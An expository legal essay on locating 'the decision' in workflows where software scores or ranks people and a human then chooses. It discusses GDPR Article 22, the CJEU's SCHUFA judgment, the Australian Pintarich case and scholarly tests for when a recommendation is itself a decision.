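# Locating the decision when software recommends and a person chooses

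## What is the problem of locating a decision, and why does it matter?

Locating a decision means identifying which step in a workflow settled what happens to someone, when software produced a score, ranking or proposal and a human then selected or signed. Lenders, employers, welfare agencies and visa offices often use such workflows. The question matters in law because several statutes attach rights and duties to "a decision" without defining the term.

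Suppose an employer advertises five posts and 1,000 people apply. Software ranks all of them, a recruiter sees the top 50, and a manager hires 5. At which step did the employer reject the other 995? Perhaps the manager rejected them all, since nobody had won or lost a job until the manager chose. Or perhaps the ranking rejected the 950 people whose applications nobody opened, and the recruiter and the manager rejected only the remaining 45. One could also point to whoever set the cut-off at 50, possibly months before anyone applied. All of these accounts fit the facts, but they differ on which facts to call a decision.

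A *recommendation* is any output of software that a person is supposed to use in reaching an outcome: a score, ranking, flag, shortlist, draft or proposed option. The *final human act* is the last step at which a person selects, approves or signs before the outcome takes effect. In the example, this is the manager's choice of five. Any earlier step is an *upstream step*, whether software or a person performs it, so the ranking and the recruiter's reading are both upstream steps. The *affected person* is the applicant. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the software in its own workflow, here the employer. The *provider* is the company that built or supplied the software, including one that sells finished scores but keeps the software to itself.

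### The text of Article 22

The best-known rule that depends on where a decision is located is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Its first paragraph gives every "data subject", the person the data describe, "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". Such processing includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The right covers only decisions that have legal effects on the person or "similarly significantly" affect them.

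*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), adapting an analysis by Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave, breaks this sentence into four conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest on a single basis, that basis must be automated data processing, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The first condition is a formality when a computer refuses a loan on the spot. But in a workflow with several steps, we have to settle which step was the decision before we can say whether it was solely automated or how badly it affected someone.

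The GDPR's preamble helps only a little. Recital 71 gives two examples of what the rule is for: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and e-recruiting "without any human intervention". In the hiring example, a person does intervene, for 50 of the 1,000 people.

Article 22 has three exceptions, set out in *Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl, 2025). An organisation may take a solely automated decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must provide its own safeguards, which must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data,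 such as data about health or ethnic origin.

Recital 71 adds an explanation of the decision to these safeguards, but Article 22 itself does not mention one. Scholars argued for years over whether a right to an explanation exists, and by 2023 the large majority of commentators had concluded that it does (Davis and Schwemer, 2023, *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*).

In the GDPR and the laws modelled on it, a *solely automated decision* is a decision based only on automated processing. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, now defines it as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This definition is clearer about the human involvement than about the decision. In the hiring example, the manager was fully involved in the hiring but nobody was involved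 in the ranking, so whether the decision was solely automated depends on which step counts as the decision.

### What depends on the location

Most immediately, the location of the decision determines whether Article 22 applies. If the decision is the manager's choice, a person made it, and none of the 995 can invoke the article unless the manager rubber-stamped the software's list. If the decision is the ranking, software alone determined the outcome for 950 people, and the employer needs one of the three exceptions and the safeguards that go with it. The same issue arises outside hiring, since much automated decision-making supplements human judgment. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that such systems appear to escape the prohibition.

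Human intervention matters in two ways under Article 22. Its presence takes a process outside the rule, and when a process falls inside the rule, the affected person can demand it as a remedy. If only the manager's choice counts as the decision in law, an applicant whom the software ranked 700th has no right under Article 22 to have a person look at her application, because the manager looked at 50 applications from other people.

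Where the decision is located also affects who must comply. The GDPR puts the duties on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how personal data is processed. An employer that runs a ranking tool on its own applicants is normally the controller for both the ranking and the hiring, so treating the ranking as the decision changes the employer's duties but doesn't shift them to anyone else. But when a separate company computes a score for its own purposes and sells it, locating the decision in the score puts the duties on the provider, while locating it in the final human act puts them on the deployer. In the *SCHUFA* case before the EU Court of Justice, for example, a credit agency produced the score and a bank refused the loan.

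Where the decision is located also affects what the organisation must explain. Davis and Schwemer point out that a broader reading of "decision" gives an organisation more decisions to explain. An explanation of the manager's choice would cover why these five candidates were better than the other 45 on the shortlist. That doesn't help the applicant in 700th place, who needs to know why she was ranked there. She may not even learn that there was a ranking. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?* that organisations must inform people when they use their data for solely automated decision-making. An employer that locates the decision with the manager will conclude that this particular duty does not arise.

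The same goes for contesting the outcome. An applicant who contests the ranking could argue that the software misread her qualifications, whereas contesting the manager's choice would mean challenging a comparison that didn't include her. Even if she contests the ranking, her position is weak. Parviainen (2026), in the doctoral dissertation *AI and Algorithmic Recruitment Systems under EU Law*, finds that applicants often lack the information they need to detect a breach and struggle to prove one in court. Those who succeed may get only money, because someone else has the job by then.

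Many other duties apply wherever the decision lies, which limits what an employer gains by keeping a person at the end of the process. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, concluded from its study of the case law that the GDPR's general principles, including fairness, and its general transparency requirements cover automated decision-making whether or not it qualifies under Article 22. The employer also needs a lawful ground for processing the data, and must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks, before certain kinds of processing. These include systematic and extensive evaluation of people "based on automated processing" that leads to significant decisions, a provision that omits the word "solely". The ICO accordingly asks for an assessment in both solely and partly automated recruitment in its *Automated decision-making and profiling for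 recruitment and selection*. An applicant outside Article 22 therefore still has some protection, but lacks the specific rights to have a person step in, to be heard and to contest the result.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, changed the legal consequences of where the decision is located. As *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains, the Act permits solely automated decisions by default and prohibits only those that use special categories of personal data, roughly the sensitive data mentioned above. In return, the organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British employer that accepts that its ranking is the decision would usually no longer need an exception, but it would have to provide these safeguards to 950 people. It could avoid that duty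 by locating the decision with the manager. Critics of the Act worry about this incentive and expect it to produce token human involvement.

### Where the problem comes from

The rule is older than the GDPR and was first written for a simpler case. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) traces it to a French statute of 1978 that prohibited automated court decisions and restricted other automated decisions with legal effect. A court judgment has a judge and a date, so the question of where the decision lies hardly comes up. The EU took up the French idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive.

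Yet the drafters of the Directive already had mixed workflows in mind. The European Commission, in a 1992 commentary that Davis and Schwemer quote, warned that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", to which a human decision-maker may attach too much weight. The warning concerns a person who still formally decides. The adopted text nevertheless applied only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and the rule has kept that limit ever since.

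In 2001 the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, in an early close reading of Article 15, pointed to the difficulty of "distinguishing decisions from other processes". Little came of the remark at the time, because authorities and courts seldom applied the article. *The European Union general data protection regulation* repeats the description of it as a "dead letter". Courts therefore had few occasions to settle what its terms meant.

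Reuben Binns and Michael Veale took the matter up twenty years later in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), the article that gave the problem of "locating decisions" its name. Their subject is what they call multi-stage profiling: processes with several stages, some manual and some automated, which may affect different people in different ways. Using stylised examples based on real systems, they raise five complications for Article 22:

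1. An organisation may provide adequate human input in general and still leave software to deal alone with a subset of the people concerned.
2. It is unclear where in the process the decision itself lies.
3. The "significance" of a decision could depend on any effect it might have, or only on the effects it turns out to have on a particular person.
4. An automated upstream step may foreclose an outcome, so that no human being further down can choose it.
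5. Concentrating on the final step may distract from upstream steps and from how much they matter.

The point about significance is the least obvious of these, but the hiring example illustrates it. The software ranks one applicant 30th and another 700th, in the same run and by the same method. The applicant ranked 30th goes on to the recruiter, and the one ranked 700th goes no further. If only realised effects count, the ranking significantly affects the applicant ranked 700th but perhaps not the one ranked 30th, and the employer cannot know whom Article 22 protects until the software has run. If potential effects count, the ranking is significant for all 1,000 applicants, including the five who get jobs.

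In a 2022 review in *Jotwell*, a journal that publishes reviews of legal scholarship, Mireille Hildebrandt calls the focus on the final step perhaps the most serious of the five, because earlier automated steps shape the options from which the last person chooses. Her example is software that infers how much a customer is willing to pay. Its output may feed into human decisions on insurance, housing, credit or recruitment, but Article 22 does not apply to it because a person makes the final decision.

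Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators will arrive at clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic settings. They argue from the structure of such processes and do not measure how often the hard cases occur. There are signs they were right to worry. Adams-Prassl, writing four years later, describes significant inconsistencies between the decisions of courts and data protection authorities across the EU, even on when a decision is based solely on automated processing, and thinks *SCHUFA* has added to the confusion.

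Courts can also leave the question open. In a Dutch case about SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, the claimants argued that submitting a risk report on someone was already a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) reports that the court found that submitting the report had a significant effect on the person but no legal effect, and declined to say whether the process met the GDPR's definition of automated decision-making. The court could leave this undecided because it could weigh the same effect under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but a claimant relying only on Article 22 would have needed an answer.

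Davis and Schwemer found in 2023 that the literature had still not dealt with the problem robustly, and called for further work on it in connection with AI. They propose reading "decision" broadly enough to include some recommendations. Adams-Prassl asks whether the law should have a general ban on automated decisions. He would prefer rules for particular contexts, such as the EU's Platform Work Directive, under which a human being must take any decision to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Narrower rules would spare many organisations the question of who took a decision, but it would still arise in some cases, such as when software flags a courier for dismissal and a manager clicks "confirm".

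Courts, regulators, legislators and scholars have proposed four kinds of test for locating a decision. Under the first, the decision is the last human act, so in the hiring example the manager rejected all 995 applicants. Under the second, the software's output is itself a decision, at least for the 950 people whom the ranking kept from the recruiter. The third depends on the quality of the human involvement, meaning whether the recruiter and the manager were able to depart from the ranking and gave the applications real consideration. The fourth depends on how far the ranking determined the outcome, regardless of who signed at the end.

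## What counts as a decision, and can one workflow contain several?

The GDPR does not define "decision", and EU law has no general definition. The EU treaties use the word for a type of official act by an EU institution, but as Davis and Schwemer point out, Article 22 clearly means something else. Lawyers have therefore relied on ordinary usage, the GDPR's preamble and the purpose of the rule. Organisation theorists have their own definitions, devised to explain how firms and agencies work.

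### Definitions from law and organisation theory

Davis and Schwemer begin with Lee Bygrave, who wrote in 2001 that making a decision about someone ordinarily involves "the adoption of a particular attitude, opinion or stance towards that person". In a later commentary, he distinguished decisions from stages that "prepare, support, complement or head off decision making". In *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024), Palmiotto takes Bygrave to mean a stance with binding effects.

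In the hiring example, the manager who picks five people has adopted a stance towards them. The applicant in 700th place is a harder case, because software has no opinions. But her rank leads the employer to treat her application as not worth opening, and that looks like a stance. Bygrave's list of other stages doesn't settle the matter. The ranking prepares a decision about the 50 people on the shortlist and heads one off for the other 950. On a literal reading, it would therefore not be a decision about those 950, although nobody will ever consider them individually. Bygrave probably did not intend so strict a reading, since he thought the word "decision" in the 1995 Directive should be read broadly and somewhat loosely. He also accepts that a decision may be an interim action in a process that contains several.

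Recital 71 also supports a wide meaning, since it says that a decision "may include a measure". Putting an application on a pile that nobody reads could count as a measure even if nobody issues a ruling. But the recital's two examples, the credit refusal and the automated recruitment, are complete outcomes. They show that a decision can be informal, but are little evidence of whether a step towards an outcome can be a decision.

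Herbert Simon is the standard reference on decisions in organisation theory. Meyer and Werner (2024), in *Making Choices Rational*, report that he defined a decision as a choice between alternatives. The decision-maker lists the options, works out the consequences of each and compares them. Simon also divided the process into three stages, which are roughly intelligence (noticing that something needs deciding), design (developing possible courses of action) and choice (selecting one). If only the choice counts as the decision, the manager made it, although the software drew up the list of 50 alternatives the manager chose from.

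Henry Mintzberg built on Simon's stages in a 1976 paper. A reader summarises his scheme in a comment on Jessica's post about decision tasks, on a statistics blog at Columbia University. Its last phase, selection, has three routines: screening ready-made options, evaluating and choosing, and authorising. In the hiring example, the ranking would be screening, the manager's comparison would be evaluation, and a director's approval of the five names, if required, would be authorisation. On this scheme the software takes part in the selection itself, and the final human step may involve the least selecting.

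Jessica proposes a more formal definition. In a decision task, someone chooses from a set of possible responses, and the quality of the response depends on a fact that is still uncertain. There must also be a rule for scoring the response once the fact is known. The response can be a number, such as a probability. Her definition concerns people in experiments, but the same structure fits software that predicts how well each applicant would do the job. The prediction is a response to one task, and the recruiter uses it as information in another. Under this definition, it is normal for a workflow to contain several decisions. The definition has no legal authority, and one reader of the post objected that people also make decisions when nothing is uncertain.

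All these definitions assume that a decision exists. Meyer and Werner contrast Simon with Robert Burgelman, who found that the chip maker Intel's strategy had changed long before management formally decided to change it. Internal rules and processes had produced the shift, and the formal decision only confirmed it. Something similar could happen in recruitment if recruiters gradually stop reading past the first page of a ranked list and the employer later adopts "top 50" as its policy. An organisation theorist can conclude that there was no single moment of decision, but a court applying Article 22 has to find one or hold that the article doesn't apply.

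### The argument for several decisions

Davis and Schwemer discuss an example tool, LEGALESE, which retrieves similar past cases for an official deciding, for instance, whether someone should receive a welfare benefit. On the conventional view, the tool recommends and the official decides, so Article 22 does not apply. Davis and Schwemer reject two assumptions they see behind this view, namely that automated processing leads in a straight line to a single decision and that the relevant decision is always the last one.

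They begin with the text of Article 22, which refers to "a decision" without restricting this to a final one. They consider Bygrave's definition a sound place to start, but too open to settle the meaning on its own.

Davis and Schwemer next read the article in its context. They take the word "measure" in Recital 71, and examples that go beyond formal proceedings such as those of a tribunal, as signs that the legislature did not want a formalistic reading. Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the EU Court of Justice in *SCHUFA*, had inferred from the absence of a definition alone that the legislature intended a broad meaning. Davis and Schwemer agree with his conclusion but remark that he cited no authority for it.

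Their argument from purpose is stronger. The GDPR exists to protect fundamental rights, and Article 22 is meant to limit the damage automated decisions can do to them. They argue that it would be absurd if an organisation could escape the article by placing a human somewhere in the process, even one whose involvement made no practical difference. They add that the Court of Justice tries to close gaps that defeat the purpose of a law, and has nearly always read data protection law in favour of the individual. This last point is a prediction about the Court and weak evidence of what the word means, but it was fairly accurate. Six months after their paper, the Court held in *SCHUFA* that a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

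The obvious objection is that this reading makes the word "solely" meaningless, while courts presume that every word in a statute has an effect. If Article 22 covers processes in which a person plays a real part, it is unclear why the legislature limited it to decisions based solely on automated processing.

Davis and Schwemer reply that a decision with human input stays outside the article, as the text requires, but that a separate, earlier decision may be solely automated. In the hiring example, the manager's choice of five would remain a human decision, and the ranking before it would be an automated one. The "solely" requirement would still apply to each decision separately.

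The reply is logically sound, but if each step can be a decision, "solely" excludes very little. Almost any workflow that uses software, if divided finely enough, contains a step that no person takes part in, such as sorting applications by date of arrival. Some other part of Article 22 would then have to keep trivial steps out. For Davis and Schwemer, that part is the requirement of a legal or similarly significant effect.

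Davis and Schwemer consider this an advantage. European guidelines require an assessment of whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful, but they can find no interpretive justification for that requirement. On their reading, an organisation should instead look at how the automated decision affects the person, and the less a human contributes, the greater the effect of the automation.

This works well for the applicant in 700th place. Her rank eliminated her, and we don't need to know how carefully the manager read anyone else's application. The applicant in 30th place is a harder case, because the recruiter opened his application and rejected it. Whether his rank had a significant effect on him depends on how the recruiter used the ranking. If the recruiter read the application without regard to rank, the rank had hardly any effect beyond getting the application read. If the recruiter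 worked down the list and stopped paying attention after the first 20, the rank may have been why he didn't get the job. Asking how the recruiter used the ranking is much the same as asking whether the recruiter's involvement was meaningful.

The Advocate General's opinion, on which Davis and Schwemer rely, has the same feature. Pikamäe called the effect on the person "the decisive factor", but treated a negative credit score as a decision when the bank gives it "paramount importance", which is a condition about the bank's conduct. Asking about effects therefore removes the difficulty for people whom no human considered, but for everyone else the difficulty becomes how to interpret "effects". This is still some progress, because no human considers most of the applicants in a process like the hiring example.

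It also leaves open how large an effect must be. Palmiotto describes a tool that the UK Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. As a result, officials examined some applicants more closely than others. The Home Office maintained that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Even if an allocation can be a decision, someone still has to judge whether closer scrutiny and a longer wait affect a person as seriously as a legal effect would.

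### The Australian requirement of a mental process

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. An authorised officer, Mr Celantano, discussed the debt with Pintarich by phone in early December 2014, and the two men came away with different ideas of what they had agreed. Celantano then entered some information into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name and sent it without Celantano reading it first.

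In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him that it had issued the letter in error, and in May 2016 it waived only part of the interest. Pintarich argued in court that the office had already exercised its power to waive the interest in December 2014 and could not exercise it again.

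All three judges on appeal agreed with Pintarich that the letter meant he would owe nothing more if he paid the lump sum. They disagreed on whether anyone had made that decision. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, required both a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority therefore found that there had been no decision to waive the interest, and Pintarich lost.

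The majority took their test from a 1999 refugee case about when a tribunal member's signed decision became final. Nobody in that case doubted that the member had reached a conclusion. The majority accepted that their own issue was different and that the test might not suit every issue, but saw no reason not to apply it to a waiver of interest. They conceded that the result might seem unfair and might leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters, but thought such a situation "unlikely to arise very often".

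Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano was doing his ordinary job and had the authority to waive the interest, and nothing in the letter would have alerted Pintarich to a mistake. Kerr compared the case to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it unread. Such an official has made a decision, even if it is not the one he intended. Kerr also thought the requirement of a mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

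Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, agrees with Kerr on how common such cases would become. She cites a journalist's 2017 count of 29 legislative provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that expressly authorise computers to make decisions. In October 2018 the High Court refused Pintarich permission to appeal on the ground that his case had insufficient prospects of success, which Huggins regards as a missed opportunity. Senators afterwards questioned the heads of the tax office about the case, and one of those heads, Neil Olesen, agreed that the letter did not reflect well on the office and promised steps to make computer-generated letters reliable.

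The majority's test cannot serve as a definition for Article 22. If every decision required a human mental process, no decision could be based solely on automated processing, and the article would protect nobody. The judges were interpreting a power that Australian tax law gives to an official, and the software in the case drafted a letter and assessed no one. Their disagreement is still relevant to Article 22. The majority looked for a conclusion in somebody's mind, while Kerr looked at what the organisation did and how it would appear to others. When the employer's system sends a rejection email to 950 applicants whose applications nobody read, that looks like a decision by Kerr's approach, but by the majority's, nobody decided anything about those people as individuals.

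The manager may, however, have rejected them by implication. Pintarich had relied on a 2015 case in which two organisations applied to the Shire of Broome, in Western Australia, to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The state's appeal court held that the shire had refused one application by granting the other, even though it might not have considered a refusal. The majority in *Pintarich* distinguished the case because it concerned the right to a review and its facts were unusual. But having 1,000 applicants for five posts creates a similar situation, so the polo case lends some support to the view that the manager rejected all 995 unsuccessful applicants. That view would establish that a person rejected them, and when, but it wouldn't explain why any particular applicant was among the 950.

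### Software as the executor of an earlier decision

The decision could also be located before the software runs. In *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?*, an opinion piece, Kalev and Vranjanin, two privacy managers in industry, argue that software often only executes a decision that people have already made. Their simplest example is a website that accepts only credit cards issued in the United States. The software rejects a European card, but the business had already decided to refuse such cards. Similarly, if a hiring manager advertises that applicants need three years' experience or a degree, software that rejects applicants with neither is carrying out the manager's decision. Kalev and Vranjanin conclude that Article 22 should not apply to this kind of processing, although the company remains accountable for it.

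The argument works best for a fixed rule with a clear criterion, such as a requirement that applicants have a degree. Someone chose that rule and can give reasons for it, so it would be odd to say that the software decided the job required a degree. A clerk who applied the rule would reach the same results as the software, and a rejected applicant's objection will usually be to the rule.

Even here, though, the argument proves less than Kalev and Vranjanin want. A manager who requires three years' experience has adopted a policy but has not yet taken a position on any particular applicant. Article 22 is headed "Automated individual decision-making", and the individual decision comes only when someone or something applies the policy to an applicant. Recital 71's example of an automatic credit refusal makes no exception for lenders who use simple criteria. Software applying the manager's rule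 may also have to work out from a CV whether two part-time jobs and a year of freelance work amount to three years' experience. Kalev and Vranjanin acknowledge that the data protection authority of the German state of Saxony took the stricter view in its activity report for 2019, which treated automated filtering of applicants for ranking and interview as automated decision-making even when people had set the criteria beforehand. They reply that this should depend on how precise the criteria are and whether the software has any room to decide.

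The argument is weaker when the score is learned. A model trained on the records of past employees may rank applicants by a combination of features that nobody selected. People chose the training data and what the model should predict, but none of them decided that a particular applicant should rank 700th, or could have predicted that she would. Kalev and Vranjanin concede this point. In their view, software makes a decision when it determines which data to use and how, and executes one when its logic is fully traceable and follows a flowchart.

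However, traceability is a poor guide to who decided. Some learning methods produce a short decision tree that anyone can follow, even though no manager chose its branches. People may also deliberately choose all 200 weighted criteria in a points system without any idea how a given applicant will score. The execution argument depends on whether a person settled in advance how cases like this one should come out, and a flowchart is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

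The hiring example combines a learned ranking with a fixed cut-off. Whoever set the cut-off at 50 made a human decision with serious consequences, but it determined only how many applicants were left out, while the ranking determined which ones. Raising the cut-off to 100 would have helped the people ranked 51st to 100th, but not the applicant ranked 700th. Knowing who set it therefore at most partly answers the question of who decided against her in particular.

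### Palmiotto's taxonomy

Palmiotto responds to these difficulties by classifying what the software's output is for. She works from a survey by Derya Ozkul of the technology that European authorities use in migration and asylum cases. In most of these cases a person remains involved, so Article 22 seldom applies. She distinguishes four uses:

| Use | What the software does | Example | A solely automated decision under Article 22, in her view? |
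|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decision | Produces the outcome without meaningful human involvement | Norway grants some citizenship applications automatically | Yes |
| Automated triage | Sorts cases and assigns them to staff | The UK's scheme for EU residents after Brexit matched applications to caseworkers by complexity | No |
| Automated suspicion | Flags people for further investigation | A UK tool flags possible sham marriages | No |
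| Automated evidence | Supplies a finding that helps to prove a fact | German software estimates an asylum seeker's dialect from a recording | No |

To place a system, she asks whether the outcome is a decision, what role the human plays in it, and what the human does with the software's output. Then she asks which fundamental rights are at stake. The categories can overlap. For example, the British tool for detecting sham marriages flags couples for investigation, but a caseworker who later considers an application for permanent residence can also see its risk assessment and use it as evidence.

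Palmiotto differs from Davis and Schwemer over the earlier steps. When the marriage tool flags a couple, officials may interview them, visit their home or delay the wedding by up to 70 days. Davis and Schwemer could call the flag a decision because of these effects. Palmiotto says it is not one, because officials decide whether to investigate and whether to delay the wedding. She recognises several decisions in the workflow, all made by people.

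Her scheme also protects the couple in other ways. If a flag amounts to suspicion, the law on suspicion should apply, so the suspicion must be reasonable and concern the individual. She finds this approach in the Court of Justice's judgments on the screening of air passengers. The Court required a person to re-examine each match before the authorities took any measure against the passenger, and it did not try to classify the screening as automated or partly automated. Likewise, if the output is evidence, the person it concerns must be able to see it and comment on it. Much of this can be argued without settling where the decision lies. But these arguments depend on rules that bind public authorities, and a rejected job applicant would have fewer such rules to invoke against a private employer.

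Palmiotto offers the taxonomy as a beginning and invites specialists in other areas of public law to extend it. The hiring example shows one place where it needs this. The ranking resembles triage, but in her examples of triage every case goes to a member of staff, whereas the 950 lowest-ranked applicants go to nobody. Her question about the human role in the outcome would class their cases as solely automated decisions. Yet the solely automated decisions she found in migration were all favourable, such as a permit granted at once, and everyone else got a caseworker. For the 50 people on the shortlist, the same ranking is triage, and it becomes something like evidence if the recruiter takes a high rank as proof of ability. Anyone applying her questions to such a system has to ask them separately for each group of applicants.

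## When is a score or recommendation itself the decision?

The EU Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21), the credit-score case mentioned above, which it decided on 7 December 2023.

### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells businesses information about consumers' creditworthiness. Its software assigns a person to a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as they did. The resulting score is the probability that she will, for example, repay a loan.

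A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and outlined its method, but withheld which data it had used and how it had weighted each item, saying these were trade secrets.

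SCHUFA added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, a view it had long held. According to PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies*, SCHUFA thought that if anyone made an automated decision, it was the customer, such as a bank that turned someone down solely because of the score.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a solely automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The phrase "draws strongly" comes from that question, and the Court of Justice repeated it in its answer.

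The Wiesbaden court also found that a bank may refuse a loan despite a good score, perhaps because the applicant has no collateral. But in consumer lending, it found, a poor score leads to a refusal in almost all cases, even if the investment looks profitable. These findings are about lenders in general. Noguera, in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that a bank employee made the final decision on OQ's loan, but the judgment does not include that finding or any other about how this lender used her score.

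### The Advocate General's opinion

Pikamäe (2023), in *Conclusions de l’avocat général M. Priit Pikamäe*, an opinion that did not bind the judges, considered whether the decision was the score or the bank's refusal to lend. He thought it impossible to choose between them in the abstract. In his view, a decision is a binding position, while a recommendation in principle has no consequences in law or in fact. Whether a score binds depends on how the lender has organised its process. If the score predetermines the outcome, the bank merely applies an existing result, and looking only at the refusal would be "excessive formalism".

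Pikamäe then interpreted the word "solely" to allow a person at the bank to take part, as long as that person cannot influence the causal link between the automated processing and the outcome. The bank's internal rules and practices should generally leave it no discretion in applying the score. He left it to the national courts to establish whether a lender meets this demanding standard. Yet on the facts reported from Wiesbaden, he was satisfied that a score "tends generally" to predetermine the bank's decision, and concluded that the bank's part was purely formal. If a bank's staff sometimes lend to people with poor scores, the score could still generally predetermine its decisions, but the bank could fail the stricter standard.

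The English version of the CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-634/21* (2023) proposed an answer that covered a lender that "draws strongly" on the score "in accordance with consistent practice". Silveira (2023), in *Automated individual decision-making and profiling*, commented before the judgment that both expressions could largely undermine its impact. In her view, people also need protection against the inferences software makes about them, whether or not anyone bases an automated decision on those inferences. The Court dropped "consistent practice" but kept "draws strongly".

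### The Court's answer

The Court read Article 22(1) as applying only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

On the first condition, the Court observed that the article covers acts with significant effects as well as legal ones, so the concept of a decision is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The second condition was met because everyone agreed that SCHUFA was profiling people, and the score was calculated automatically. On the third, the Court relied on the finding that a poor score almost always leads to a refusal, and so affects the person at least significantly.

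The Court considered the bank's behaviour only under the third condition, as evidence of the score's effect. Pikamäe had considered the human at the bank under "solely", where any real human influence could take the process outside the article. The Court applied "solely" only to the calculation of the score, in which no human at SCHUFA took part. The Verfassungsblog article calls the order curious and suggests that the Court reversed the first and third conditions. The result is close to Davis and Schwemer's broad reading of "decision".

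The Court found support for this reading in the purpose of Article 22. If only the bank's refusal could be a decision, SCHUFA could refuse OQ the information that the GDPR grants to people subject to automated decisions, on the ground that it had not taken any. Even if the bank had taken an automated decision and owed her an explanation, it generally could not give one, because it received a number and did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would circumvent the article. Pikamäe had also said that the bank could not properly check the assessment if she contested it, or correct or erase data it had never collected.

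The resulting test applies to a credit agency that uses personal data to calculate automatically how likely someone is to meet future payment commitments. This calculation is "automated individual decision-making" if a third party receives the figure and "draws strongly on that probability value to establish, implement or terminate a contractual relationship".

"Strongly" may be too weak. The language of the case was German, and LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) quotes the German text. In that text, the test is whether the third party's conduct depends *maßgeblich* on the score, which can mean "decisively". The French text of Pikamäe's opinion has *de manière déterminante*, and even the English judgment says at one point that the score must play "a determining role". These wordings suggest that the score must come close to determining the outcome,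 whereas an English reader might take "strongly" to cover a lender that gives the score a lot of weight among other factors.

If a score is a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. One exception is for decisions authorised by national law, and the law that might have authorised the score in this case was paragraph 31 of the German data protection act. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it, partly because the paragraph regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, so its judgment does not establish that SCHUFA broke the law in OQ's case. The judgment also does not relieve the lender of responsibility. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, describes the duty as falling on the agency "rather than just on the lender", and the Court left open whether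 a lender's refusal may be a second automated decision.

### One score, several lenders

SCHUFA could send OQ's score of 85.96% to two banks. One might automatically refuse everyone who scores below 90%. The other might read the score together with payslips and account statements, and regularly lend to people who score in the low eighties. Although SCHUFA does the same thing in both cases, on the Court's test it has taken a decision about OQ in the first case and probably not in the second.

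This is awkward for an agency that wants to comply. As the Verfassungsblog article points out, some duties to inform people apply before the agency processes the data, so it would need to know in advance whether the score was going to be a decision. Often it can't, because employers and insurance companies use credit scores too, and each may rely on them to a different extent. The article suggests treating every score from a credit agency as a decision, and mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible model. Under that act, agencies must disclose scores to consumers and describe the main factors that lowered them, regardless of what anyone does with the scores.

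That would be simpler, but Article 22 requires a significant effect on the person, and it is hard to see what effect a score has if every recipient ignores it. Pikamäe thought a negative score could by itself restrict people's freedom and stigmatise them, but he too said that whether it was a decision depended on the lender's reliance on it. The American approach may be better as a disclosure rule than as a reading of the word "decision".

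The Court also didn't say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". Its only guidance is the finding that a poor score leads to refusal in almost all cases. We don't know how it would treat a lender that refuses 70% of people with poor scores, or one that refuses 95% of them after a review that could have led to approval. A high refusal rate doesn't by itself show that the score caused the refusals, because a careful lender that looked only at income and debts might turn down many of the same people. The Wiesbaden finding is more persuasive because of the remark that banks refuse people with poor scores even when the investment looks profitable, which is some reason to think the score caused the refusals.

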